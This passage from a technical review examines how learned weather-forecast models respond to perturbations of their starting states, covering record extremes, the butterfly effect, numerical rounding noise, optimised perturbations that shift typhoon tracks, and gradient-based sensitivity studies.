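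Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to fail in the same way, but they tested only one. Later work on record-breaking weather is more encouraging. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensemble models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. The learned models were better at almost every lead time for heat and cold beyond the local records of 1979 to 2021, although their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for heat and confirmed it with station observations.

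Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that testing only on extreme events can make a good forecast look biased. Suppose a perfect forecast gives an average of 38 °C with a typical uncertainty of 2 degrees. If the tester keeps only the days that reached 42 °C, the forecast looks 4 degrees too cold. This effect may explain part of the poor record of single learned forecasts on extremes, but it can't explain the cyclone result, because Sun and colleagues compared their models on the same 20 storms and varied only the training data.

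The two findings are compatible if conditions that set a local record also appear elsewhere in the model's training data. A temperature that is unprecedented in one place may be common in others, and a global model can learn from those places. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS predicted the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. Strong cyclones in another ocean presumably helped FourCastNet in the same way.

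*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that a rainfall generator trained without the 96 most extreme storm periods in its data still produced storms in the excluded range. But the generator was given both the initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. A weather forecaster has to work out from the starting state alone that a storm will become extreme.

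## Very small differences between starting states

A tester can also measure how quickly a model's forecasts separate when it starts from two realistic states that differ by less than any instrument could detect. In most learned models, the forecasts separate far more slowly than in physics-based ones. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect or part of the reason learned models forecast so well.

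### Paired runs

The tester makes two or more copies of a starting state, adds a slightly different perturbation to each and runs the same model from all of them. The tester usually measures how far the forecasts separate using difference kinetic energy (DKE), which rises with the square of the wind differences. The tester then repeats the experiment with perturbations 10, 100 and 1,000 times smaller.

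If differences of every size grow at the same rate, each tenfold cut in the initial difference adds the same amount of time to the useful length of the forecast. If errors double daily, each cut adds 3.3 days, and ten cuts would add more than a month.

Sensitivity to very small differences between starting states is a feature of ordinary chaos, and the standard example is a system of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Popular accounts call any such sensitivity the butterfly effect. Palmer (2024) gives the familiar version, in which a wingbeat in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas a week later. In the strict sense, the term applies only when smaller differences grow faster, so that each reduction in the initial difference extends the forecast by less than the one before and the total forecast time stays finite. To show the butterfly effect in this strict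 sense, a tester has to compare growth rates across several sizes of perturbation, because ordinary chaos also makes forecasts sensitive to their starting state.

### Where the limit comes from

Small features of the atmosphere change faster than large ones. At scales below about 400 km, the energy of the wind falls with wavenumber $k$ roughly as $k^{-5/3}$, which implies that an eddy of size $L$ turns over in a time proportional to $L^{2/3}$. Halving the size multiplies that time by 0.63. Suppose an error takes 12 hours to spread from eddies of 200 km to eddies of 400 km. It then takes 7.6 hours to spread from 100 to 200 km, 4.8 hours from 50 to 100 km, and so on down. The sum is finite:

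$$\frac{12}{1-0.63} \approx 32\ \text{hours}.$$

An error grows to a scale of 400 km within 32 hours, however small the eddy in which it begins. Lorenz made a similar argument in 1969 with a simplified model of turbulence, and concluded that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages in which tiny differences grow in detailed physics-based models. In the first, they grow in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, where condensing water releases heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds in two nearly identical runs no longer match. In the second, gravity waves and the outflow from cloud tops carry the differences outwards, and the winds adjust towards geostrophic balance. In the third, the differences grow as ordinary forecast errors do,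 until they reach the largest scales.

Today's forecasts start in the third stage because their initial errors are already large. According to Selz and Craig, the fast error growth from small scales would dominate only if those initial errors fell to about 10% of their current size.

Nobody can observe the limit directly, because that would take a second Earth, identical except for one tiny change. The evidence comes instead from theory and physics-based models, a fact that matters for the dispute described below.

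### Learned models in the same test

Selz and Craig (2023) ran the first such test of a learned forecaster in a pilot study, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They started all runs on 26 June 2021 because of that day's thunderstorms over North America. They took the perturbations from ECMWF's ensemble of assimilation runs, which estimates the real uncertainty in the analysis, and applied them at full size and at 0.1% of that size.

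When the starting differences were full size, the two models behaved similarly. Pangu-Weather lost some spread on the first day, and after three days its difference kinetic energy (DKE) was 1.9 times lower than ICON's, which made its wind differences about 27% smaller. When the starting differences were reduced to 0.1% of that size, Pangu-Weather's DKE only tripled in three days and ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's, so its wind differences were about 300 times smaller. The two models' three-day wind forecasts were still about equally accurate, with errors of 4.6 to 4.9 m/s, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the gap in DKE.

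The 2026 study tested six learned models and ran ICON on grids from 2.5 to 80 km. The 80 km version is about as smooth as most of the learned models. Besides the speed of early growth, Selz and Craig checked whether the differences grew where it was raining, began at small scales, came mainly from air spreading out or flowing together, and formed a different pattern from full-size errors. ICON passed all these checks at every resolution, at least qualitatively, so smoothness alone doesn't explain why the learned models failed.

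In their last check, Selz and Craig looked for a limit by running 45-day forecasts at ten perturbation sizes, from 100% to 0.1%, and recording when DKE reached a quarter of its saturation level. They left out the 2.5 km version of ICON because it required too much computation. One of the learned models, NeuralGCM, is a hybrid that solves the equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes.

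| Model and processor | Fast early growth | Limit as perturbations shrink |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Strong | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | None | None |
| FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM on a CPU | None | None |
| FourCastNetv2 and GenCast on a GPU | Weak | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM on a GPU | Moderate | About 17 days |
| GraphCast on a CPU | Moderate | About 17 days |
| GraphCast on a GPU | Strongest of the learned models | About 15 days |

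After about two days, differences grew at similar rates in every model, so the learned models reproduce the slower growth that dominates ordinary forecasts. Both studies used a single starting date and five runs per experiment, but the date is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A later experiment with the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather showed the same slow growth over 24 starting dates.

### Rounding errors that look like chaos

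The table lists processors because the fast growth in the learned models was mostly numerical noise. In FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on an ordinary processor (CPU) instead of a graphics processor (GPU). In GraphCast, the same change shrank the differences about fivefold. The noise was unrelated to rain, and at small scales it stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level at which real differences saturate.

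Many GPUs speed up calculations with TF32, a number format that keeps about three significant digits, compared with about seven in ordinary single precision. Suppose the analysis has a temperature error of 0.5 K and the tester perturbs the temperature by 0.1% of that error, or 0.0005 K. If temperature has a standard deviation of 10 K, the perturbation is 0.00005 in the standardised units that the network uses. Rounding to TF32 can change a number near 1 by 0.0005, which is ten times the perturbation.

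In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues guarded against this by using single precision throughout. When they allowed TF32, differences between Pangu-Weather forecasts grew noticeably faster. They also ran unperturbed copies and confirmed that the forecasts stayed identical.

That last check detects random variation between runs, which some GPUs produce, but it can't detect repeatable rounding, because identical inputs round to identical values. Two slightly different inputs may still round to different values, so a tester also needs to repeat the experiment at higher precision or on a CPU. These checks are unnecessary for perturbations as large as real analysis errors, which are much larger than the rounding errors.

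### What the training data leave out

Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data. An analysis $a$ is compatible with many true states $x$. If $M(x)$ is what the atmosphere does next, a network trained on squared error approaches the average over all of them,

$$F(a) = \int M(x)\,p(x\mid a)\,dx.$$

Even if $M$ changes sharply between neighbouring states, $F$ changes slowly, because $p$ is as wide as the analysis error. Two analyses that differ by 0.1% of that error are consistent with almost the same true states, so they should get almost the same forecast.

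Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested a broader explanation, which they call coarse-graining: the training data omit small scales, fast changes or whole variables. They used a system in which they could control exactly what was missing, known as Lorenz 96. It has 8 slow variables $X_i$ arranged in a ring, like large weather systems around a circle of latitude. Each is coupled to 32 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$, which makes 256 in all:

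$$\dot X_i = 20 - X_i - \sum_{j=1}^{32} Y_{i,j} + (X_{i+1}-X_{i-2})\,X_{i-1},$$

$$\dot Y_{i,j} = X_i - 10\,Y_{i,j} + 100\,(Y_{i,j-1}-Y_{i,j+2})\,Y_{i,j+1}.$$

The dots mark rates of change. By convention, one time unit corresponds to about five days of weather. The team trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error objective. Six predicted the future and six predicted the past. In each group of six, three networks received only the slow variables and three received all the variables. Each set of three had one network for each step length of about 36 minutes, 3 hours and 6 hours.

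The growth rates of tiny differences in the slow variables were as follows. The doubling times use the five-day convention.

| Source of the forecast | Variables | Step | Growth per time unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The equations | All | – | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network | All | 36 minutes | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network | Slow only | 36 minutes | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network | Slow only | 6 hours | 2.81 | 30 hours |

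Networks without the fast variables amplified tiny differences about eight times more slowly than the equations did, at a rate that did not depend on the size of the difference. In the network with all variables and the shortest step, differences grew rapidly and at a rate that depended on their size, much like the butterfly effect. But that network's forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the slow-only network with the longest step.

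These training data contained no analysis errors, so the butterfly effect can disappear without them. The result is still consistent with the averaging argument, since a network that lacks the fast variables has to average over their possible values. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that averaging can't be the main cause, because networks trained on squared error reproduced fast growth when they had complete data. But that doesn't rule out averaging when data are missing, because networks with complete data have nothing to average over. Their better evidence is a diffusion model they trained on output from the climate model PlaSim. It generates sharp forecasts rather than averages, and it also lacked the butterfly effect.

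Some of the accuracy lost in making the network more realistic may be due to imperfect training. Over a single 36-minute step, the network with all variables had an error of 0.038 in the slow variables, against 0.0056 for the slow-only network. Tiny differences grow by only about 12% in that time, so their growth can't explain a nearly sevenfold gap. A perfect learner would not do worse with more information. The larger task was presumably harder for a network of the same size, especially as 256 of its 264 outputs were fast variables.

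### Running Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

The team then tested the four official versions of Pangu-Weather from 24 dates in 2020 and 2021, running each one repeatedly without combining it with the others. They measured how long the forecast height of the 500 hPa surface kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6. This skilful range fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour version to 2.0 days with the 1-hour version. As the time step shortened, small differences went from growing slowly, at a rate independent of their size, to growing fast, at a rate that depended on it. In the 1-hour version, their growth approached that in ICON. The differences also grew first at small scales and then spread to larger ones, as theory predicts.

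Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this is the real butterfly effect. The fastest growth in the 1-hour version did not always occur where it was raining. At the smallest scales, the differences exceeded the physical ceiling. Part of the growth at high latitudes came from unphysical instability, so the team excluded everything poleward of 60° when averaging DKE.

The Lorenz 96 results don't directly predict the Pangu-Weather results either. In Lorenz 96, shortening the step hardly changed the growth rate if the fast variables were missing, and ERA5's 31 km grid leaves out most small-scale motion. Some small scales remain in ERA5, and shorter steps may let the model reproduce their rapid growth. But the 1-hour version also needs 24 passes for each day instead of one, so it can accumulate more error of its own. Pangu-Weather's developers knew that shorter steps gave worse forecasts,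 and they designed the short-step versions only to fill in the hours between longer steps. The trade-off between accuracy and fast growth is clear in this family of models, but its cause is less certain. One test would be to train a 1-hour model on longer rollouts until it matched the 24-hour model's accuracy. If small differences still grew fast, accumulated error could not be the reason.

Networks that predict the past also support coarse-graining. On ERA5, a network similar to Pangu-Weather was skilful 9.1 days forwards and 6.5 days backwards. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing, which normally damp small features, then amplify them. Even in Lorenz's three-equation system, errors grow 16 times faster backwards than forwards. A network that can predict the past must have learned a smoother, more reversible system than the real one.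 In Lorenz 96, networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step could not predict backwards.

### Models that generate their own ensembles

Newer models produce an ensemble from one starting state by drawing random numbers inside the network. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of them (GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the ensemble version of AIFS and a stochastic version of NeuralGCM) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They ran 50 members for five days from the same June 2021 date. In all four models, the scale at which members differed most grew with time, as it should.

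Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models poorly reproduce the fast early growth at small scales. The evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM, whose spread at wavelengths near 400 km began at less than a tenth of that in ECMWF's ensemble and stayed lower. The other three models' spread was already close to saturation at their first output, so it had little room to grow. The random numbers also create differences as large as those in operational ensembles, and the experiment didn't test smaller ones, so it can't show whether growth speeds up as differences become tiny.

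Selz and Craig raise the same objection to an earlier test of GenCast. A post on that test, *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, quotes the researcher Jin-Ho Yoon, who considers the variety in such ensembles statistical rather than physical. That may be a fair criticism of the ensembles' realism, but it is separate from the butterfly effect. In their own experiments, Selz and Craig kept GenCast's random numbers fixed so that only the starting states differed.

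### Typhoon Khanun

Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, disputes the idea that learned models lack the butterfly effect. Leung's main case is Typhoon Khanun, which zigzagged across the western Pacific in 2023. Leung reports that Pangu-Weather's forecasts of its track can be sensitive to the starting state under certain conditions. The conference abstract gives no growth rates or perturbation sizes.

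Other work on the storm makes this sensitivity plausible. *Kunyu* (2023), which introduced a learned model of that name, compared forecasts from successive analyses 12 hours apart. Pangu-Weather's first forecast showed Khanun turning near the Chinese coast, while a later one showed a track with two turns. GraphCast's forecasts changed from a near-stall off the coast to dissipation south of Japan. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) started Pangu-Weather from three different analyses and found that it kept up with physics-based models for only one to two days. However, these starting states differed by ordinary analysis errors or half a day of new observations, which are far larger than the disturbance a butterfly would cause.

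A split in the steering winds could make storm tracks sensitive to small starting differences without any butterfly effect. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) found that perturbed starting states led to different steering flows around the time of Khanun's turn. Suppose a storm is near the dividing line between two flows, and its distance from the line doubles each day. A 10 km shift in its starting position then grows to 320 km after five days, enough for a completely different forecast, while a 10 m shift grows to only 320 m. With a true butterfly effect, making the initial shift a thousand times smaller would shrink the final difference by much less than a factor of a thousand.

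Repeating the Khanun forecasts with smaller and smaller perturbations would distinguish the two. Until someone reports that experiment, the case shows only that Pangu-Weather is chaotic, which Selz and Craig did not deny. Learned models can also respond strongly to a well-chosen disturbance. Pu and colleagues used one to move a typhoon's track in FuXi by more than 1,400 km.

Leung also mentions the counterargument that a missing butterfly effect would wrongly imply unlimited predictability. It would imply this only for the model. The real atmosphere can have a limit that the model lacks, and Selz and Craig conclude that this is the case for Pangu-Weather.

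### A defect or a source of skill?

Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider low sensitivity useful for forecasting large weather systems several days ahead. They think the networks learn the average effect of small scales on large ones without the rapid error growth that comes from simulating small scales explicitly. Many physics-based models similarly leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation to simulate and hardly affect the weather. But small scales affect the weather much more than sound does. The team suspects that their absence could harm forecasts of unprecedented extremes, ensemble forecasts several weeks ahead and, most of all, long climate simulations.

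The averaging argument suggests that each side is right about a different use. A single best-guess forecast should not change when its starting state moves by 0.1% of the analysis error, because nobody can tell which version is closer to the truth. Sensitivity to such small changes does matter when estimating how much better observations would improve forecasts. Pangu-Weather's runs imply that every tenfold reduction in initial error would extend forecasts by the same number of days, without limit, whereas in ICON the gains shrink once errors fall below about 10% of today's.

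Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect harms current forecasts. They think it possibly could in rare situations where small-scale errors spread unusually fast, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone turning into a mid-latitude storm.

These comparisons all use ICON as the standard. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question because ICON's results agree across resolutions, while the learned models' results conflict with one another. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that a learned model isn't necessarily wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based one.

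Vonich and Hakim most directly challenge the two-week limit. They adjusted starting states until GraphCast's forecasts followed ERA5, which cut its ten-day error by an average of 86% over 732 dates and extended its skill to about 30 days. The same starting states reduced Pangu-Weather's average error by 21% at most, so much of the gain probably comes from offsetting GraphCast's errors. The adjustments also used the weather being forecast, which no forecaster has in advance. And a model in which small-scale errors don't grow quickly could follow ERA5 for weeks whether or not the real atmosphere has a limit. The physics-based estimate is therefore still better supported, though it also relies on models.

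A "robust" result from tiny perturbations is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is reliable. In almost any weather, predictable or not, Pangu-Weather would give nearly identical three-day forecasts from starting states that differ by 0.1% of an analysis error. Perturbations as large as real analysis errors are more informative, because at that size the model's spread after three days was only about a quarter smaller than ICON's. Even then, the result applies only to the time step tested, since the 1-hour and 24-hour versions of the model respond so differently.

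## Perturbations chosen for their effect

Random perturbations show how a forecast responds on average. A tester can instead search for the perturbation of a given size that changes the forecast most, or for the one that brings it closest to what happened. Both searches take little compute with learned forecasters, and the perturbations they find can change the forecast far more than random noise does.

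### Why random draws miss the worst case

Suppose a state has only two variables, $x$ and $y$. Over one day, an error in $x$ quadruples and an error in $y$ halves:

$$\delta_1 = A\,\delta_0, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An error of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to the $x$ axis then has length $\sqrt{16\cos^2\theta + \tfrac14\sin^2\theta}$ after a day. The largest possible length is 4, and the root-mean-square over all directions is 2.9, so with two variables, a few random draws give a fair idea of the worst case.

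Now keep the single growing direction and add more directions in which errors halve. With $n$ variables, the root-mean-square growth of a random error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16 + (n-1)/4}{n}}.$$

If one error pattern quadruples on the first day and all the others shrink by half, the root-mean-square growth factor of a random error is 0.64 for 100 variables and almost exactly 0.50 for 13 million. A tester who draws errors at random in the larger system would report that errors halve, and would miss the pattern that quadruples. More draws hardly help, because a random error of length 1 in $n$ variables typically has a component of $1/\sqrt{n}$ along any given direction, here about 1/3,600, and the largest component in 30 draws is only about twice that.

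The growing component eventually dominates the error. It grows by a factor of eight per day relative to the others, so it matches them after about four days, and the total error returns to its original size just before day six. In the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, noise returned to its original size sooner, after about four days, probably because weather has many growing directions.

### Ways to search

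The simplest search uses a gradient. Let $K$ be one number taken from the forecast, such as the strength of the wind over a certain bay. A small change $\delta$ to the starting state $x_0$ alters it by

$$\Delta K \approx g\cdot\delta, \qquad g = \frac{\partial K}{\partial x_0}.$$

For a fixed size of $\delta$, the effect is largest when $\delta$ points along $g$. Neural-network software computes $g$ by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the last forecast step back to the first. Physics-based models need a separate program for this, called an adjoint, which is built from a linearised version of the model and takes a lot of work to write.

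A gradient from backpropagation, like one from an adjoint, describes the effect of infinitesimal changes around one forecast. To find the effect of larger changes, a tester has to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) is therefore only partly right to present backpropagation as free of the linear approximation that limits adjoints to lead times of a few days.

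A gradient also requires the tester to choose $K$ in advance. Singular vectors don't, because they are the directions in which the overall size of an error grows most. The squared growth of an error is

$$\frac{\lVert A\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2} = \frac{\delta^{T}A^{T}A\,\delta}{\delta^{T}\delta},$$

which is largest when $\delta$ is the leading eigenvector of $A^TA$, also known as the leading singular vector of $A$. ECMWF has used singular vectors in its ensemble since the 1990s. They make a noticeable difference: *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* cites an earlier experiment in which adding them to the starting errors cost about a day of predictability.

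For 13 million variables, $A$ would have about 170 trillion entries, so nobody can write it down. The Arnoldi method avoids this by using nothing but ordinary forecasts. It adds a noise pattern $v$, scaled by an amplitude $h$, to the starting state, runs the model $M$ for a day and subtracts the control run:

$$M(x_0 + hv) - M(x_0) \approx hAv.$$

The next step removes the part of the result that overlaps with earlier patterns, rescales the rest and uses it as the next perturbation. Each pass strengthens the growing directions, as each day did in the example above. A small matrix records how the model changed all the patterns, and its singular vectors approximate the leading singular vectors of $A$.

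Winkler and Denhard of the German Weather Service started from 8 noise patterns and made 12 passes, for a total of 96 patterns. They repeated this every day for three winter months, perturbing wind and temperature north of 35°N. Unlike random noise, the singular vectors grew from the first step. These vectors changed temperature mainly near the ground and wind mainly at the height of the jet stream. After 48 hours, the random noise had lost most of its amplitude, and what remained looked much like the singular vectors at hour 0.

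With 96 patterns for 13 million variables, the method may miss the fastest growth. Different singular vectors grew at nearly the same rate. Winkler and Denhard think this may be because they explored so few directions. If the amplitude $h$ is too large, the linear approximation fails and the patterns may not grow at first.

The conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation, or CNOP, drops the linear approximation altogether. It is the solution of

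$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert M_t(x_0+\delta) - M_t(x_0)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \text{a chosen limit},$$

where $M_t$ is the full forecast to lead time $t$. Because of the cost, earlier work on tropical cyclones with physics-based models usually kept $t$ below 48 hours.

### Typhoons moved off course

Pu and colleagues extended the search to five days with FuXi, using 12 typhoons from 2020 to 2023 that were not in its training data. They aimed to change the forecast as much as possible in a 10° by 10° box around the storm's position on day five of the control run. A storm's position has no usable gradient, so they maximised an energy that combines differences in wind, temperature and surface pressure. The perturbation could alter wind and temperature above the 925 hPa level from the equator to 60°N and from 100°E to 180°. Each search took 200 rounds. In each round,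 they ran the forecast, computed the gradient, removed its detail finer than about 200 km, and adjusted the perturbation within the size limit.

At five days, the control runs were more accurate than ECMWF's operational forecasts, which had a mean track error of 382 km. The error was 272 km in FuXi and 364 km in WRF, the physics-based regional model used for comparison. For Typhoon Chanthu, both FuXi and WRF stayed within 100 km of the true track for all five days. Adding a perturbation about as large as a real analysis error moved the FuXi storm towards southern China, more than 1,400 km from its control position.

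That perturbation cooled the air just south of the storm's centre and warmed a patch about 800 km to the northwest. It also strengthened the edge of the subtropical high and weakened a trough over western China, more than 2,000 km away. All of these features plausibly affect where a typhoon goes, which suggests that the search found more than a quirk of the network.

Pu and colleagues repeated the search for Chanthu with other size limits:

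| Energy limit (m²/s²) | Wind and temperature changes, relative to the 0.4 limit | Track shift at day five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | half | under 400 km |
| 0.4 | same | over 1,400 km |
| 0.8 | 1.4 times | about 1,600 km |

Increasing the perturbation from half to full size more than tripled the shift, but increasing it by another 40% added only about 200 km. The storm probably has two possible courses, north or west, and once a perturbation has pushed it west, a stronger one makes little difference. A tester who tried only half-size perturbations would have judged this forecast much more robust than it was.

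The worst case also depends on the lead time. A perturbation optimised for 24 hours was concentrated around the storm, with wind changes of over 2 m/s. It pushed the storm north for two days, and then its effect faded. The perturbation optimised for five days covered a much larger area, and its effect lasted. At each target time, the perturbation optimised for that time moved the storm furthest.

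The most sensitive region also differed between storms. Typhoon Chan-hom was most sensitive to changes near its core, while Maysak and Chanthu were most sensitive to changes in their distant surroundings. In all three, applying the complete perturbation moved the storm much further than applying only the part from any one region, so a tester who perturbs only the storm, or only its surroundings, will underestimate the possible error.

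Random noise of the same energy had less effect than the optimised pattern for all 12 typhoons. Some of that advantage comes from smoothness alone, because the noise was uncorrelated between grid points, while the search for the optimised pattern had filtered out small scales. A better comparison is with "lagged" perturbations, which Pu and colleagues made from the errors of 36-hour forecasts valid at the starting time. These are smooth, realistic and usually larger than analysis errors, but they also had less effect than the optimised patterns.

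Pu and colleagues then added the FuXi perturbations to the starting states of WRF, a model built on equations of motion. The perturbations grew in a similar way, and Chanthu's forecast position again shifted by more than 1,400 km. If only FuXi had responded, the perturbations would have exposed a weakness in that learned model. Because WRF responded similarly, the sensitivity most likely comes from the weather situation, and a forecasting model should have it.

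In the WRF runs, the perturbation did more damage than the alternatives Pu and colleagues tried. They describe this as confirming its optimality, but they did not run the search in WRF itself, where some other pattern might do more damage.

### Are the sensitivities physical?

A model can respond strongly to the right regions for the wrong reasons. To check for this, Baño-Medina and colleagues compared gradients from SFNO with published gradients from the adjoint of a physics-based model. They studied Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They took $K$ to be the average kinetic energy of the near-surface wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours into the forecast.

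The two sets of gradients had very similar shapes. Both showed that the storm would have been stronger with more moisture in a narrow band of humid air west of Portugal and with drier air on either side of it. They also shared an S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind. SFNO's gradients were smoother and had lower peaks.

Baño-Medina and colleagues then turned the gradients into perturbations of realistic size, at most about 1 m/s and 1 K. Adding them raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s² in a storm where it exceeded 200 m²/s², and subtracting them lowered it by about as much. They also moved the same pattern 20° west, into a region of low sensitivity, where it had almost no effect on the forecast. This is a good control because the shifted perturbation has the same size and smoothness as the original. Pu and colleagues could have used this kind of control instead of uncorrelated noise.

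The comparison is only qualitative, since the two models used different analyses, grids and measures of humidity. Two of SFNO's sensitivities were odd. Its forecast of the surface wind was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this. SFNO also depended much more on geopotential than on any other variable, both in Xynthia and in two typhoons. This dependence may explain why sea-level pressure responded less to the perturbations than it had in the physics-based model.

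Geopotential complicates perturbation tests. Warming a layer of air makes it thicker and lifts the pressure surfaces above it. Many physics-based models calculate geopotential from temperature and pressure, so it adjusts automatically. A learned model takes temperature and geopotential as separate inputs. If a tester warms the air but leaves geopotential unchanged, the initial state is physically inconsistent, and a model that relies mostly on geopotential may respond little to the warming. The searches in FuXi and in the 24-hour Pangu-Weather changed only wind and temperature, so they may have missed larger responses.

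Researchers can also test a gradient inside the model that produced it. In *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) computed the gradient of forecast error with respect to the starting state for ConvCastNet, a small model with a 3° grid. They then ran forecasts in which they kept nudging one part of the atmosphere towards ERA5 and measured how much the rest improved. The regions with large gradients overlapped those where nudging helped most. Mid-latitude errors depended mainly on upstream weather and sea surface temperature.

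Correcting the initial conditions in the tropics made almost no difference to forecasts for the middle latitudes, and the gradients in the tropics were also tiny. The two methods agree, but both use ConvCastNet, so both will miss the influence of tropical disturbances if the model fails to carry them towards the poles. Perkan and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors did spread from the tropics to the middle latitudes, so this result needs checking in another model.

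Harmful perturbations can also be deliberate. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) altered less than 0.1% of the measurements given to GenCast, keeping the changes within the range of natural noise. GenCast then forecast extreme events that did not occur or missed real ones. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers detected fewer than 3.1% of the manipulations.

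### The 2021 heatwave

Gradients can reduce a forecast's error as well as increase it. Let $L$ be the mean squared difference between the forecast and ERA5, averaged over all lead times up to some limit. Repeating the step

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

with a small $\eta$ leads to a starting state whose forecast follows the recorded weather more closely. Because $L$ depends on the later weather, this works only in hindsight.

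The first major test was the Pacific Northwest heatwave of late June 2021. Temperatures reached 49.6 °C and broke Canada's record by 4.6 K, according to *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024). The paper cites a study in which none of the physics-based long-range models started on 17 June, ten days before temperatures began to peak, predicted how hot it would get.

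Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, optimised GraphCast's starting state and cut the ten-day forecast error in the region by more than 90%. Starting Pangu-Weather from the same state improved its forecast by a similar amount. The improvement remained when they removed the small-scale part of the changes. They concluded that model error was unimportant here, which would mean the original forecast failed because of its starting state.

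Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, questioned this. From ordinary starting states, the eight learned models they tested could predict the heatwave up to about seven days ahead. When they ran the models from the optimised state and from a member of a large ECMWF ensemble that had predicted the heatwave 12 days ahead, forecast accuracy varied widely. In 1,000-member NeuralGCM ensembles, more than one starting state led to an accurate forecast. They suspect that these states work by cancelling model errors.

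If the optimised state were simply closer to the truth, most good models should benefit from it, so the variation between models is evidence that it is not. The fact that several starting states work is weaker evidence, because the temperature of one region is a tiny part of the global weather. Even a perfect model could produce the right temperature there from many different starting states, most of them wrong elsewhere.

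### Optimised starts and the transfer test

The heatwave is a single, unusual case. In their later study, Vonich and Hakim optimised 732 starting states, two for each day of 2020, for a version of GraphCast with a 1° grid. They first fitted two days of weather, then lengthened the window three days at a time up to 14, because the gradient of a long forecast is too irregular to follow from the outset. Ten-day error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every forecast.

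These are reductions in squared error. The average reduction in root-mean-square error is about 63%, which is still very large. The changes to the starting states were about as large as typical analysis errors: 5 m in the height of the 500 hPa surface, 0.3 K in temperature at 850 hPa and 0.4 m/s in the west–east wind at 200 hPa.

Such small changes can have a large effect by removing the part of the error that grows. After a few days, small differences between GraphCast runs double about once a day. The squared error of the optimised forecasts took 5.8 days to double, which corresponds to almost 12 days for the root-mean-square error. The search probably removed most of the fast-growing error and left patterns that grow slowly. More than ten million adjustable numbers for each forecast gave it plenty of freedom to do so.

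The same states helped Pangu-Weather much less. Its squared error fell by 21% on day four, when the benefit peaked, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. In root-mean-square error, the reductions were about 11% and 38%. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

It is tempting to read the transferred share as the part of the change that corrected the starting state, but simple algebra shows why that doesn't work. At a given lead time, let $s$ be the error that has grown from the starting state, and let $m_G$ and $m_P$ be the errors that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather add. Suppose the effects simply add up and a change to the starting state has the same effect in both models. A perfect optimisation in GraphCast adds a correction $c$ that makes $s + c + m_G$ zero. In Pangu-Weather, the remaining error is then

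$$s + c + m_P = m_P - m_G.$$

If the two model errors have the same mean square $m^2$ and a correlation $r$, and neither is correlated with $s$, Pangu-Weather's squared error goes from $\overline{s^2} + m^2$ to $2m^2(1-r)$. Very different situations can produce the same improvement:

| Squared error from the starting state | Squared error from each model | Correlation between model errors | Pangu-Weather before | Pangu-Weather after |
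|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 100 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.6 | 100 | 80 |

In the last row, the original starting state was perfect and the optimisation made it worse, but Pangu-Weather improved by 20% because the two models made similar mistakes. Similar mistakes are plausible, since both networks learned from ERA5. In the first row, more than half of the original error came from the starting state, but the improvement is no larger than in the last row.

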